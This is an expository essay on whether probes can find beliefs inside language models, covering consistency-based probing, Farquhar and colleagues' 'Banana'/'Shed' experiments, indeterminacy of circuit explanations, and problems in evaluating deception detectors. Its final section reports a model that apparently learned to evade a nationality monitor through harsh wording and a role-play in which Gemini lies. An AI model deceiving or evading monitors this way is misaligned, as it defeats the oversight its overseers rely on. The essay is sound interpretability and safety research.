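Burns and colleagues tried the method with six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of these questions. For the other five, the method's probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained with the right answers. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They took this as evidence that a probe could find what a model knows even when the model produces false answers.

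The loss doesn't determine which side is true. A probe that accepts every falsehood and rejects every truth can have as low a loss as one that gets everything right, much as an agent with the goal −*R* can behave exactly like one with the goal *R*. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe gave more right answers. They suggested that sentences joined by "and" could identify the true side without using known answers, since such a sentence is true only if both its parts are. Quine's linguist identified "and" in much the same way.

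### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss leaves far more undetermined than which side is true. Suppose our probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to all the others.

- For the even questions, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0.
- For the odd questions, the loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0.

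Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each set has a probe with a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that we can change any probe to give whatever answers we like without changing its loss, once we correct a slight bias in the loss formula towards low probabilities.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A probe that only adds up weighted activations may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including several on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending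 in "Shed".

In a second experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion attributed to someone called Alice. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the probes predicted these wrong answers, although they did well on other topics. The probes' results also closely matched those of a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, with no consistency requirement. This suggests that the consistency requirement had contributed little to the original success.

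Nobody would conclude that Chinchilla has a belief with the content "Banana". That interpretation meets charity's requirement of coherence but fails its other requirement, because it has nothing to do with what the questions are about.

Alice is a harder case, because her opinions are about the right subject and might be consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues expect that even methods with stricter consistency requirements would confuse a model's own beliefs with those of people it represents. Similarly, a novelist can keep track of what the murderer and the detective each think without agreeing with either. We can't tell from coherence which beliefs are the novelist's own, but we can from what she says and does outside the book.

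The probes in the second experiment may not even have detected Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a probe might only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice in the prompt. We could begin to test which is right by having Alice say that she loved the film, so that the words no longer match.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state inside a language model should meet for us to treat it as a belief. They think a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Three of the standards, accuracy, coherence and use, resemble parts of charity that philosophers had applied to whole people.

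| Standard | What it requires | Closest part of charity | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model mostly represents truths as true, where we would expect it to know them | Davidson's correspondence | A feature that separates "Banana" from "Shed" |
| Coherence | The statements it represents as true fit together | Davidson's coherence | A feature that treats a statement and its denial alike |
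| Uniformity | The same kind of representation works for different subjects | No exact equivalent | A feature that tracks truth about cities but not about insects |
| Use | The representation helps determine the output | Lewis's rationalization | Information that the model stores but never uses |

Uniformity has no exact equivalent in Davidson's or Lewis's work, because they didn't look for individual beliefs in particular places in the brain. The closest equivalent is the rule that an interpreter must use one scheme throughout. If we could use a different probe for every topic, we could find "beliefs" wherever we wanted them.

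Accuracy and coherence alone do not show that a probe detects truth. Friedman and Duede describe a probe that performed well on plain statements but failed on negated ones. They also list other things that a probe for truth might be detecting, such as whether experts widely believe a statement. Truth and expert belief differ only where the experts are wrong. We can test the two explanations on scientific errors that have since been corrected, but not on questions to which nobody knows the answer, which are the ones we would most like to ask. The explanations would still be different even where we could not test them, so this is underdetermination.

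Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet we often have true beliefs because they help with that. A model might similarly represent what is true because doing so helps it predict text. This argument answers the objection but doesn't show that any model represents what is true, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to finding that none does.

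### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods miss an important distinction between belief and what the philosopher Michael Bratman called *acceptance*. A barrister may accept, for the length of a trial, that her client is telling the truth. She plans her questions around this and keeps her argument consistent with it, whatever she privately believes. Something that a model merely accepts could affect its output, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it might meet many of the requirements for belief.

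We tell acceptance from belief by what people do when circumstances change. What we accept depends on our purposes, while what we believe should depend on the evidence, so the barrister might refuse to lend her client money once the trial is over. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference. They conclude that researchers should first study how a model behaves in a wide variety of conversations, with different instructions, tools and earlier text, and only then interpret what is inside it.

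They support this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with electrical fields, and researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers had to watch the fish hunt to learn that these signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

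Smolin and Wilder's experiment provides some of the behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede want. A model that merely accepted that a patient was healthy might change its mind as the harm from missing the disease increased. With capable models, one number predicted the choices well across very different levels of harm, as we would expect if the degree of belief stayed the same and only the stakes changed. This favours belief over acceptance, at least for these questions. It also suggests that attributing belief to a model and attributing acceptance to it are competing hypotheses, not just two ways of describing it.

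Friedman and Duede are right that we can't interpret an internal state without knowing what difference it makes to behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires some of this knowledge, as do experiments like the one with the altered Othello board. But sometimes two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation we can arrange, and then we may have only the system's internals left to examine.

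### Several explanations of one small network

Even complete knowledge of the inside may not give us a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to calculate simple functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and check each against the criteria that people in the field normally use. Many passed:

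- Different parts of a network, called *circuits*, could each reproduce its behaviour.
- The same circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects.
- The same algorithm could match different places in the network.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. Cars commonly have two brake circuits, and either can slow the car. Someone who describes one circuit is right unless she claims it is the only one. Similarly, a network may have two circuits that can each produce the same behavior, so an accurate description of one doesn't rule out the other.

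Other explanations differ only in notation. Suppose a unit's output is high when both its inputs are high and low otherwise. The unit computes "and" if high means yes, but it computes "or" if high means no, because its output is then no only when both inputs are no. We can convert either description into the other by swapping yes and no throughout.

Different algorithms pose a more serious problem. To find out whether exactly one of two switches is on, we could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. We could also check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. These methods have different intermediate steps, so researchers test which one a network uses by interfering with it partway through its computation. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can pass tests of this kind for the same network. They had complete access to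 each network, so the ambiguity didn't come from missing facts about it. The field's usual criteria therefore leave the choice between the algorithms indeterminate. A stricter criterion might settle it, just as the discovery of absolute zero gave meaning to ratios of temperature.

Rival accounts of how a network reaches an answer can agree about what it represents as true, so indeterminacy about the method doesn't make the system's beliefs equally indeterminate. Similarly, one child may add 27 and 35 by starting with the tens and another by starting with the units, yet both come to believe that the answer is 62.

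A more general result threatens even that agreement. Researchers often explain a network by *causal abstraction*, which means matching each variable in an algorithm to some feature of the network's activations. If we change that feature, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would if we changed the variable. Most researchers match them with *linear* maps, which only multiply activations by fixed weights and add them up, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if we allow maps of any complexity.

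The proof closely resembles Putnam's argument that we can make a false theory true by choosing suitable pebbles for its words to refer to. It also resembles encoding 16 unrelated answers in a single number. In each case, an interpreter who can use any rule can build the result she wants into the rule. A long enough program could interpret raindrops on a window as chess moves, but that wouldn't show that the raindrops are playing chess. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that networks are indeterminate.

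We can easily forbid such rules, but it is harder to say exactly which rules to allow. If we insist on linear maps, we may miss something a network really represents in a more complicated way. If we allow more complicated maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Lewis tried to solve the same problem with natural properties, and Dennett with short descriptions. Both proposals exclude the absurd interpretations, but two moderately complicated ones might still be about equally good.

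### Labelling a lie

These uncertainties make it harder to build a detector that can tell when an AI system is deceiving people. To test a detector, its builders need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we don't yet have the examples we need. They are concerned with *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

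A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. Many cases lie between these. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsh wording. We could test this by telling the model that the monitor is off, or that it now checks for harsh wording. If the model changes its summaries in response, habit is a poor explanation.

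Role-play causes another difficulty. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, and also described its own upright posture and racing adrenaline. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often said an AI safety researcher. It can be true both that the character lied and that Gemini wrote a story, because the two claims are about different subjects. But someone testing a deception detector still has to decide whether it should flag the response.

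A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong evidence could persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, in which case its false answers were honest. The rival explanation is that Gemini was following an instruction. The difference between the two prompts and Gemini's response to evidence both count against this explanation, but neither rules it out.

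Smith and colleagues explain why such cases are so hard to settle. If we know any two of a person's beliefs, goals and actions, we can usually work out the third. We can assume that animals want food, safety and mates, but we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models. In a conversation, a model only produces text, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. Coding agents give us more evidence because they also take actions.

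Researchers could look for simpler targets, such as statements that a model knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also rely on the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but this would help only with deception that appears there, and a more capable model might leave it out. Without reliable examples of deception, nobody can show that a deception detector works well enough to justify a drastic step such as withdrawing a system from use.

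Most of these disputes are still open, and better experiments could settle many of them, but Smith and colleagues expect some indeterminacy to remain. In their example, a man arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe it is on the bed, or in his coat, or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about exactly which of these he believes. A lie detector could still work despite this much indeterminacy. He believes on every one of these interpretations that the card isn't at the office, so he would be lying if he told the guard it was in his desk upstairs.
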